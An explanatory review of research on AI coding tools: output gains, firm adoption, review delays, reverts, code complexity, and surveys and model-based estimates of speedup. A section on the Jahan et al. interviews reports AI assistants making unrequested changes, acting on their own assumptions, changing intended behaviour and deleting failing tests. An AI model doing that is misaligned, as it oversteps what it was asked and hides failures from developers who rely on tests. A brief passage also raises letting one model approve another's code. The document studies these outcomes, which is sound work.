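In Cui's three randomised company experiments, Copilot raised pull requests by 26%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. The matched comparison gives an 11% rise for autocomplete, near the bottom of that range. The closest trials for agents are METR's two, which found a 19% slowdown in early 2025 and an uncertain speed-up later that year. They timed individual tasks and did not separate agents from other tools, so they can't confirm or refute a doubling of commits. However, the gain among early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Those users had started months earlier, so a busy spell at the time of adoption wouldn't explain the rise.

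The study also covers only public code, while most professional programmers work on private code. GitHub's internal data for November 2025 show that public traces identified 24% of the people who used its autonomous agent, and that public work accounted for 73% of those people's use of it. The study therefore covers most of its own developers' use of the agent but misses about three-quarters of the agent's users, including most of those at firms that never publish code.

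### More apps, but no more use

A GitHub release may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores. The number barely changed on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, but grew or stopped shrinking in the other three.

| Store | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, 2026 | Share with almost no users, start to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
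| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April) | 79% to 86% (fewer than 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 (mid-year) | slight rise (fewer than 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (mid-year) | 18% to 31% (fewer than 10 downloads) |

To measure use, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Despite thousands of additional apps, the totals were flat for Apple and Google Play and continued an earlier decline for Chrome extensions.

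The researchers offer two explanations and can't tell which is right. AI may have lowered the average quality of new apps, either because their makers still have to test and polish them by hand or because easier coding attracts projects that few people want. Or the new apps may be as good as before, and AI may mostly have made good software harder to find because more apps compete for the same search rankings, recommendations and spare time.

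They also conclude that the new apps haven't given people a better choice, because a rising share fails to attract even a small audience, but that goes too far. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the total number of new apps rose by more than half, as it had by April 2026, the number that found some audience may well have risen too. People who find a slightly better app for tracking migraines would not show up as more use, because they would have used another app anyway. Store data also leave out software that firms write for themselves, and ratings are a crude measure of how useful an app is.

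### Adoption in 718 firms

Chen and Stratton studied work inside firms, which the GitHub data mostly miss. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, gave them records of about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar meetings and entries in the task-tracking program Jira. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took some longer than others. These differences in timing allow a difference-in-differences comparison, as long as the delays were unrelated to how fast each firm was already growing.

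Assistants such as autocomplete had small effects. Commits rose by 9%, and the gains of 12% in lines of code and 5% in pull requests could have been due to chance. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Neither type of tool had a significant effect on the number of Jira issues firms resolved or larger projects they completed. An issue usually counts as resolved once the work is in use, so resolved issues are a fairly good measure of finished work. For agents, the data ruled out a gain of more than 12%.

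Firms might have resolved the same number of issues because each issue had become bigger. To test this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found that the average prediction didn't change. This would detect bigger tasks, but probably not better work on the same task, such as more thorough testing. Jellyfish suggests that some of the saved time went into such work, and that cautious firms used AI mainly for low-risk maintenance. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring these effects, so it has an interest in telling managers to measure more closely.

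The firms had not clearly cut jobs either. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering employment, so firms could have cut one engineer in eight without the study detecting it. Total employment could also fall by less than 2.9% despite substantial engineering cuts, because engineers are often a small part of the workforce. If they are 15% of a firm's staff, cutting a tenth of them reduces the total by only 1.5%.

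### The later version

Chen and Stratton revised their paper on 14 November 2026, using data up to August from 655 firms. The new estimates are all higher, according to the summary in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Agents raised lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 36% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the last result is on the border of statistical significance. The 13.7% is slightly above the 12% that the August version had ruled out, so the conclusion that agents had no effect on finished work seems to have depended on the period and the firms in the sample.

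The change could mean that firms needed time to benefit, that the tools improved, or that the sample differed. It also brings the two studies' results closer together. In the GitHub data, interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, about 30% as much. In the firms, pull requests rose by 36% and issues by 13.7%, nearly 40% as much.

The gains in code still differ a lot, with commits up 109% among GitHub developers and 20% in the August data on firms. Much of this difference comes from who is counted, since a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its developers ignore the tool. If a third of them used agents and each made 60% more commits, about the gain for the most active GitHub developers, the firm's commits would rise by 20%. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), which measured whole projects instead of individuals, also reports a smaller gain, with agents raising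 commits by 28% to 38%. But low take-up can't explain why issues rose less than code, since it would shrink both gains in the same proportion.

### What happened in code review

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. In the November version, pull requests took 56% longer to get approval. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each grew by almost 60%, and reviewers left 39% more comments on each change. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, adds that reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, though pull requests were no larger than before. It also quotes a junior engineer whose project had only one approver, who looked at the engineer's work about once a week.

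The extra change requests suggest that the drafts were worse, since overload alone would make reviewers slower to start but wouldn't necessarily make them ask for more changes. Chen and Stratton's model allows for both problems. Stricter rules could also be responsible. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after outages caused by AI-generated commits, the company began to require a senior engineer's approval for any code written with AI. A rule like that would slow approval even if the average draft were as good as before.

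Firms moved people towards review. In the November estimates, coding time fell by 23% and review time rose by 43%. Since pull requests rose by 36%, reviewers spent only about 5% more time on each one, so the delay seems to come mostly from waiting and from changes going back and forth, not from closer reading. Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* found a different pattern for earlier tools. Tasks that were mostly coding made up 54% of engineers' work before adoption, and Copilot and Cursor raised that share by one percentage point.

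Hiring more reviewers may not help much, because 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. New employees have to learn the code before they can review it well, and the people who could teach them are the reviewers who are already busy.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without much thought, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study. Bug reports per developer had not changed significantly, which fits his new view that reviewers were catching the additional faults. If bug reports stayed level while resolved issues rose by 13.7%, firms had about 12% fewer reported bugs per resolved issue. But he notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

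According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects were merged faster than people's in every month studied. They were also less likely to receive any review, though the gap in review was narrowing. Many developers may accept the work of their own agents. Slow review is therefore a less convincing explanation for the small gain in releases on GitHub than for the small gain in firms. Deciding what to build, testing it and preparing it for users may matter more on GitHub. Deciding what to build can also hold firms back, since a team can't resolve issues that nobody has written yet.

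### Whether newer tools relieve the reviewers

The agents in the GitHub study ran on 2025 models, which newer models have since replaced. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. Agents could ease them by writing code that needs less correction or by doing some of the reviewing.

Automated review is already common. *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure of more than 60 million reviews by Copilot, and says an agent takes part in over one in five reviews on GitHub. In the November data on firms, 79% had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and approval took 56% longer. Either the tools didn't save reviewers much work, or approval would have been even slower without them.

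*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a firm that set its developers a "2x" target for merged pull requests. Developers merged about 12% more when they started using AI and up to 50% more as they used it more, but the firm took ten months to reach its target. A study that ended after six months would have missed most of the gain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the most eager users may have been those whose output was rising anyway.

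Each reviewer at this firm eventually handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed level, so the firm had no obvious sign of harm, but people were reading less of the code, which its measure of success did not capture.

In Chen and Stratton's November simulations, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current speed. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341%. Woodruff worries that figures like these will encourage managers to speed up approval however they can. A firm could do that with smaller changes and better tests, or by letting one model approve another's work, and its time-to-approval chart would look the same either way.

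## Defects, reverts and upkeep in real code repositories

The number of bug reports stayed level in the firms that Chen and Stratton followed, but bug reports miss faults that nobody noticed or wrote down. Code repositories provide a fuller record because Git stores every later change. Researchers can check whether a team reverted an accepted change, how soon someone rewrote it, and how complex the code had become six months later.

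Studies of code repositories have mixed results. Most that follow individual changes find that AI-written code lasts about as well as human code, but those that follow whole projects find that the code becomes more complex after people adopt AI coding agents.

### Reverts within 90 days

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests written between December 2024 and July 2025 for public projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Five AI agents wrote 33,596 of them, and people wrote the other 4,027. For each merged pull request, Kraishan searched the next 90 days of commits to the file it had changed most for messages that described a revert.

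| Author | Merged requests followed | Reverts within 90 days | Share of requests merged | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 83% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 59% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 65% | 96 |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | 76% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 43% | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 54% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would explain, and in opposite directions. An average for "AI code" would hide this and mostly reflect Codex, which wrote more than half of the agents' pull requests.

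These figures don't establish that Codex writes better code than people, because nobody assigned the tasks at random. A developer might give an agent the small, well-specified fixes and do the risky redesign themselves. Teams also review some agents' work more closely than others'. Review records exist for only 5% of Codex's requests, compared with 51% of Copilot's, and a project where nobody reads the code closely will probably revert less of it. The human requests all came from 810 repositories where agents had also worked, but most of the agents' requests came from other repositories, so the table partly compares different projects.

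The search also misses bad changes that a team rewrites without calling the rewrite a revert. As Kraishan describes the method, it could wrongly count a revert of another change to the same file, which may be why the revert rate for people's changes is as high as one in nine.

Kraishan also looked for security problems in the 8,933 requests that contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. A program searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest one of eight weaknesses, such as a password written into the code. It found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of people's. Passwords and similar secrets account for much of the gap (0.9% for agents and 2.2% for people).

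Pattern matching flags harmless code, such as a dummy password in a test, and misses weaknesses such as a missing permission check. Kraishan corrected an early pattern that matched ordinary import lines and inflated the count in one category about 150-fold. The laboratory tests of AI-written code, which used real attacks or formal checks, found problems at a rate far above 2.9%, though they used tasks where security mattered.

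Differences in size complicate these comparisons. Claude Code had the worst security result, with a pattern in 9.5% of its requests, but its requests were also by far the largest. If every 50 lines had a 1% chance of containing a pattern, a 500-line change would have nearly a 10% chance. Size lowers Claude Code's churn score, because Kraishan divided the number of later commits to the file by the number of lines in the original change. Claude Code scored 0.5 per 100 lines, against 5.3 for people. Two or three later commits would give a score of about 0.5 for a 500-line change and about 5 for a 50-line change, so most of the tenfold difference is probably due to size.

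### When counting decides the answer

Companies that sell tools for measuring or checking code have encouraged the idea that teams soon throw away AI-written code. GitClear, which sells software for analysing developers' work, studied 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024 and reported that duplicated code grew fourfold. It also reported that developers revise more code within two weeks of writing it. These trends cover all code during years when AI use was rising, so they can't show that the tools caused them. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, and CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, gain customers when managers worry about AI-written code, so their defect statistics also need caution.

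GitClear's claim led one group of researchers to follow individual lines of code. Their first study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that AI-written code was not modified sooner than human code in the same projects. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab asked how much that result depended on their counting method. They followed every line added in 2,802 merged pull requests across 215 repositories until it was changed or until the end of 2025, at least five months later.

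Suppose an agent makes 11 changes to a project. One adds 1,000 lines, and people later modify 50 of them. The other ten add 50 lines each, and people later modify 20 lines in each. People have then modified 17% of the agent's 1,500 lines, but an average of 37% of the lines per change, because ten of the 11 changes had 40% of their lines modified. If people modify 25% of human-written lines in changes of every size, the agent's code lasts longer than human code when every line counts equally, but not as long when every change counts equally, and both calculations are correct.

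Something like this happened in the real data when Devin, an autonomous agent, added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme in one pull request. Those lines made up 42% of all the Devin code in the study, and only 4.8% of them had changed by the end. Rahman and colleagues compare groups with a hazard ratio, the chance that someone modifies a still-untouched agent line at a given moment divided by the same chance for a human line. A ratio above 1 means people change the agent's code sooner.

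| How the study counts Devin's code | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Every line counts once | 0.90 |
| Every line counts once, without the pdfme request | 1.42 |
| Every pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Every block of consecutive added lines counts once | 1.56 |
| Every line counts once, including generated files | 0.39 |

The ratio of 0.39 comes from program-generated files that some projects store, not from Devin. Regenerating a file replaces all its lines at once. Most of these lines came from human pull requests, largely from a single file, so including them made human code look short-lived.

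Tracking a line of code through later changes is also harder than it seems. If someone inserts a line at the top of a file, every line below it moves down, and a method that tracks lines by position will count them all as changed. When Rahman and colleagues checked such a method by hand, only 36% of the modifications it identified were real. Their own method was right 99% of the time.

The last choice is whether to treat each line of code as independent evidence. One commit in a project called lingo.dev restyled 128 of Devin's lines so that they would pass an automatic check, and counting those as 128 separate pieces of evidence makes a result look much more certain than it is. The interval around Devin's 0.90 runs from 0.88 to 0.91 if every line is treated as independent, but from 0.43 to 1.89 if the calculation allows for lines in one project tending to change together. The researchers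 tried 22 combinations of counting choices that compared Devin's code with human code across all the projects. Fifteen showed people modifying Devin's code sooner when lines were treated as independent. Only three did when the calculation allowed for lines changing together, no more than the team got by shuffling the labels at random.

The results for the four other agents, which people supervise more closely, hold up better. For these agents, 42 of the 44 combinations gave a ratio below 1, so their code seems to last at least as long as human code. Copilot accounted for most of this effect, and its lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects. For Devin, the comparison within projects found no difference, but only 31 projects contained both Devin and human code, too few to detect a difference smaller than threefold.

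Long-lived code may still be bad. People may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody uses the feature, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. *Will It Survive?* also found that a file's size and recent history predicted later changes better than the agent's code did, so survival depends heavily on which file the code is in.

Studies also conflict on defect fixes, which are a more direct measure of quality. Rahman and colleagues report that Xia and Miller followed 182 repositories for a year and found that the rate of defect-fixing changes was 49% higher for agents' lines than for human ones. But when Rahman's team applied a similar design to their own data, agent code received fewer fixes than human code if a program classified the commits mainly by keywords, and more if language models classified them. Neither difference could be distinguished from chance.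 After correcting for classification errors, they estimated that about a quarter of later changes fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

Another study in their review, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that the odds of a verified fix to the same file within 30 days were 62% higher after an agent's pull request than after a person's. Rahman's team couldn't test this because their data had no verified fixes, so the study remains some of the better evidence that agents introduce more defects.

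### Complexity across whole projects

A team may never revert a change that makes the project harder to work on, because nobody has an urgent reason to undo complicated code that works. Researchers have to measure the whole project over time to detect this kind of damage.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 public projects that adopted the Cursor editor between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that had none. They followed both groups month by month until August 2025 and compared them using difference-in-differences.

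In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Static warnings from SonarQube, a code-checking program, rose by 30% on average after adoption. Cognitive complexity, SonarQube's score for how hard code is to follow based on its branches, loops and nesting, rose by 42%. Neither increase faded during the six months the researchers tracked.

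He and colleagues argue that the complexity caused the slowdown, and in support they found that projects with more warnings and complexity in one month added fewer lines in the next. But part of the contrast comes from the measures, because lines added is a monthly rate and complexity is a running total. A developer who uses Cursor to build a prototype in March and returns to the usual pace in April will show a brief burst of speed and a lasting rise in complexity, even if the code is ordinary. The estimates adjust for project size, so growth alone shouldn't explain the whole rise. The researchers also couldn't see how much anyone used Cursor after committing the file. Most projects were small, with a median of three contributors, so one person losing interest could end the gain in speed.

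In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu applied the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests. Most projects adopted the agents between April and July 2025, and the data run to November. They split adopters by whether the project had already used an AI editor such as Cursor. They matched 401 projects with no sign of earlier editor use to 606 comparison projects, and 117 projects that had used an editor to 73 comparison projects. In the table, an asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance.

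| Average change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agents, no earlier AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agents, after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

Projects without an earlier AI editor gained speed and mostly kept it for six months, but their code complexity rose from 21% above the expected level in the first month to about 49% in the sixth. Projects that already had an AI editor gained speed for two or three months at most. By month six, they were making about 35% fewer commits than expected, and their complexity was still high. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already made the easy gains. They were also larger and more popular,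 which may have made it harder to merge so many changes.

The evidence is weaker for projects that had already used an AI editor. Their complexity was already above the comparison group's two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agent had begun to raise it. The study also included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests, which leaves out teams that tried an agent and gave up, and those teams probably gained least.

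Duplication barely moved in any of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile with GitClear's fourfold growth unless other causes were at work.

The two studies agree on complexity, but all three people who wrote the second also worked on the first, and both used the same method and checking program, so a flaw in one would probably affect the other. It is also unclear how much a higher complexity score matters. In Patel and colleagues' CodeThread experiment, standard complexity measures did not predict which code would make an agent fail at its next task. Deeply nested code may be harder for people to work with than for agents. If agents do most of the later work, some of the complexity that these studies measure may never cause problems.

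### Who does the upkeep

So far, people do most of the upkeep on AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of the commits that first changed a line of it. Agents made 25% of the commits that modified Devin's code in the first week after merging, and 14% over the whole period. When an agent did change AI-written code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. The data end in December 2025, and agents probably do a larger share now.

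The work may also fall on particular people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied the preview of GitHub Copilot that ran from June 2021 to June 2022, when the tool only offered autocomplete. GitHub officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript, and gave access mainly to people at Microsoft and GitHub. The researchers therefore compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned public projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, such as C++ and Java, for a year before and a year after the preview began.

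Projects in the supported languages received more code, commits and pull requests. Each pull request needed 2.4% more rework, which Xu and colleagues measured by counting commits added after it was submitted. They also looked at 1,699 individual contributors. The core contributors, the quarter who had made the most commits before the preview, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Among the rest, the least active increased their commits by 43.5%.

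This pattern would worry any project that depends on a few experts. It also resembles what Chen and Stratton found in firms, where people moved from coding to review after their employers adopted agents. But the study's design could produce much the same pattern by itself. The busiest quarter of contributors in one year will include some who were having an unusually busy year and will do less in the next. The least active will include people who were on leave or had just joined, and they will tend to do more. The equation that Xu and colleagues give doesn't separately subtract the same drift among core contributors in the comparison languages, so some of the fall and rise may have had nothing to do with Copilot.

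Xu and colleagues also had no record of who used Copilot. They inferred use from the programming language, so any other change in 2021 that affected Python projects but not C++ projects would look like an effect of Copilot.

They treat the extra rework as a sign of technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder. That reading is doubtful because the rework happened before the code was merged. It took reviewers and authors some time, but the faults they fixed at that stage never became debt. The 2.4% increase is also small beside the 42% rise in complexity that He and colleagues measured for a much more capable tool.

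### Written instructions for agents

If agents add complexity partly because they don't know a project's habits, telling them might help. Many teams now keep an instruction file in the repository, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which might tell agents to name every constant or to run the style checker before calling a change finished. *A Few Pages of Markdown*, by three of the Cursor researchers and colleagues, divided the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' study by whether they had such files, or more elaborate settings for agents, in November 2025. Of the 509 projects it could still trace, 273 had at least one of these.

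The main comparison covers projects that had not used an AI editor before adopting agents. After adoption, complexity rose by 53% and warnings by 24% in projects without instructions, compared with 27% and 14% in projects with them. Commits rose in both groups, somewhat more in the one without instructions.

The order of events makes it hard to conclude that the instructions restrained the agents. Only 3.8% of the projects with instructions in this comparison had committed their first such file before the month in which they adopted the agent. Most wrote theirs at the same time or later, so the files can't have guided all the work credited to them in the study. The researchers argue that some teams wrote instructions because their code was already getting worse, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit. It could also overstate the benefit if the teams that wrote a file were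 the ones whose agents were working well.

Projects with instructions for an agent were also more popular and more active. Teams that write such instructions may well test and review more carefully. They may also have used better models, which the study couldn't observe.

The gap between the 53% and 27% estimates could also be due to chance. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap is about 1.3 times its standard error, and researchers usually want at least 2 before ruling out chance. The gap in warnings is only about 0.8 times its standard error. A finer breakdown of the whole sample gives some support for a real difference. Complexity rose by 54% in projects without instructions, by 40% in those with basic rules, and by no detectable amount in those that had also defined specialised agents or workflows. But that last group had only 63 projects, and the 40 most elaborate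 ones had 31% more duplicated code.

The researchers present their findings as a hypothesis for others to test. Instructions take little effort to write, so weak evidence may be enough to justify trying them, but complexity still rose by about a quarter in the projects that had them.

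## What developers report and how far to trust it

A code repository shows that a team reverted a change, but not how long the service was down or whether anyone would have attempted the change without AI. Researchers usually have to ask people for this information. Some now use language models instead to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI.

### Faster delivery and more failed releases

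The best-known survey of software teams comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, is based on responses from nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in favorable results.

DORA scores each team on throughput and instability, using respondents' own answers. Throughput combines how long a saved change takes to reach users, how often the team deploys (puts a new version into service) and how fast it recovers from a failed deployment. Instability combines the share of deployments that need immediate repair with the share the team made only because of an earlier incident.

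In 2024 DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. In 2025 AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but teams that used AI more still reported more instability. Both parts of the instability score are rates, so when instability and output rise together, users can see failures increase faster than output.

DORA looked for evidence that faster teams also repaired faults before they did much damage, which might lead some managers to accept unstable delivery. It found none. Unstable delivery was associated with worse products and more burnout, however much a team used AI.

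Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that throughput could be expected to improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. DORA also suggests that the tools improved and that people learned where to use them. But it admits that it can't explain from its survey why throughput recovered and stability didn't.

DORA's measure of adoption makes its more favourable results hard to interpret. Its 2025 score combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a problem, and how much they trust its output. Someone who trusts AI output will probably also rate the code it helped to write highly, so the link between adoption and better code quality may partly reflect that trust. The same bias makes the instability result more credible, since people who trust the tools would be expected to report fewer failures. The results also provide little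 evidence about agents, because 61% of respondents had never let AI work in the background without direct oversight.

DORA mainly concludes that AI is an "amplifier" that helps well-organised teams and worsens the problems of badly organised ones. The foreword to its report describes a pilot at Adidas. Teams that could test quickly and change their software independently increased their commits, pull requests and speed of delivery by 20% to 30%, while teams whose work was tied to the company's central business system gained little or nothing. The pattern resembles what MacDuffie and Krafcik concluded about robots in car plants, though one company's pilot is weak evidence for a general rule.

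DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), the latest report on its website in July 2026, is a guide to calculating the return on AI tools and contains no new annual survey. DORA predicts that productivity at most organisations will follow a "J-curve", dipping while people learn the tools, check unreliable output and adapt their testing, then rising far above its old level. DORA says nobody can predict how deep or long the dip will be. This makes the curve hard to test, because a firm with no gains can always assume it is still in the dip. DORA warns readers to treat the report's calculations as "a high-uncertainty estimate", according to the software news site InfoQ (2026).

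### How much more valuable the work became

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about speed and value, because AI can lead people to take on different work. Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the person worked 3.9 times as fast. But if the website wasn't much needed, the week's work was worth little more than it would have been without AI.

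The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to hire, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value produced without AI. Someone who says the same work would have taken twice as long without AI should also say they would have produced half the value, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably.

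Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

METR has reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual experiences or strong views. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first METR trial, in which developers felt faster but were slower, and may have adjusted their answers for it, possibly too much.

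METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted another two because their descriptions didn't fit what agents seemed able to do. One person appeared to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

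A survey by Atlassian, the maker of Jira, found the opposite trend. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Coding tools improved during that year, so the fall probably had another cause. Atlassian may have surveyed different people, or developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take. The ten-hour cut-off can also exaggerate a small change, since a developer whose estimate falls from eleven hours to nine is no longer counted. Whatever the cause, the figure is too unstable to be a good basis for a staffing plan.

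### What practitioners say goes wrong

People may be better at describing a particular failure than at estimating an average gain. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September.

All 20 interviewees said that AI had made changes they hadn't asked for. One requested a simple function and received a whole class (a larger unit of code) with needless file operations, so he threw it away and wrote the function again. Another asked for subscription tiers, and the AI built several without asking what each should include. Eleven interviewees said that AI sometimes went ahead on its own assumptions when the requirements were unclear. In the survey, 59% said that AI fails with ambiguous requirements, 53% with complex business rules and 43% with large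 systems.

Sixteen interviewees found it hard to work out why AI-generated code was written as it was. This matters most when odd-looking code is deliberate. One interviewee said AI had changed behaviour the business wanted, and a survey respondent said an assistant had deleted a set of tests because they were failing.

Deadlines made these problems worse. One respondent admitted to submitting AI-written code without review because time was short. An interviewee had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and still hadn't opened every file after two weeks of review.

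These accounts don't show how often AI reduces or causes technical debt. Jahan and colleagues asked each person for one case in which AI had reduced debt and one in which it had caused some, so they received plenty of both. As benefits, 46 people mentioned reorganising old code and 31 mentioned writing tests, while 33 mentioned rework as a problem. The survey also asked whether people agreed that AI "may" cause each kind of debt, and it is easy to agree that something may happen. Everyone in the study used AI, so there is no comparison with the debt the same teams would have created without it.

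Two answers suggest some caution about how respondents describe their own habits. About 90% said they regularly checked AI-generated code before using it, but 64% agreed that developers may rely on such code without proper testing. Both could be true, since people can check code by reading it without testing it. But respondents may also have found it easier to attribute a bad habit to developers in general than to admit it themselves.

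### Estimates by language models

Another approach is to estimate the speedup from the finished work. In February 2026 METR published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions run by seven of its technical staff during January. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided this by the time the staff member had spent. The result ranged from about 1.5 times as fast for one person to about 13 times for another.

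The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Trials that time one task at a time, as METR's did, would miss any gain from running several agents at once.

METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the real gain, mainly because they include work that nobody would have done without AI. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that three and a half were work of this kind, making up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If this person had spent 5 hours on work that would have taken 20 by hand, the apparent gain would be fourfold. But only 10.6 of those 20 hours would be for work they would have done anyway, so if the extra work was worthless, the real gain would be about 2.1 times. The extra work was presumably worth something, so the real gain would be between 2.1 and 4 times.

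The calculation also covers only the hours people spent with Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is at most 2.5 times as productive overall. The judge's estimates were for an ordinary experienced engineer, while METR's staff are specialists who would have done much of their own work faster.

Both parts of the ratio also contain errors. METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates and found that it was typically within a factor of two or three, and that most of its errors were overestimates. METR measured time spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. This method counts a full ten minutes for a single short message, but nothing for half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing. Checking is one of the main things people spend time on when they use agents, so the second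 error could matter more.

Epoch AI, a research group, adapted the method to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. It had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken without AI, took the middle estimate, and divided those hours evenly over the days on which the contributor had saved changes for it. It then counted the days on which one of 41 core contributors produced more than anyone could have done by hand.

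| Period | Days of work | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first figure, 2%, represents only two days, but the rise in 2026 is too large to be due to chance. The level is much less certain than the trend. The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for a typical request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day that one model estimated at 24 hours could be under 10 hours according to another.

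The trend could also be partly an artefact of how Epoch AI measured it. Epoch AI asked the models how long a person would need to reproduce exactly the code that the team had merged. If agents write longer or more complicated code than a person would, the excess counts as labour saved. In the survey by Jahan and colleagues, 69% of respondents had encountered overly complex AI-written code, so the effect may not be small. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something else. The team also makes a coding agent, so its members are among the people most likely to use one well.

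Neither method can detect bad work that people accepted. METR's judge counted a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint, and Epoch AI counted everything the team merged. A change that caused an outage the next morning would add as many hours to the total as one that worked.

### What people are in a position to know

The argument for treating these estimates as upper bounds depends partly on self-reports. Repositories don't show that a developer wouldn't have built a tool by hand, and METR learned this by asking. Developers can also say whether their work has changed. In DORA's 2025 survey, those who used AI more reported spending a larger share of their time on work they considered valuable, but they reported no less burnout and just as much friction. There is less reason to distrust these answers because they describe the respondents' own experience.

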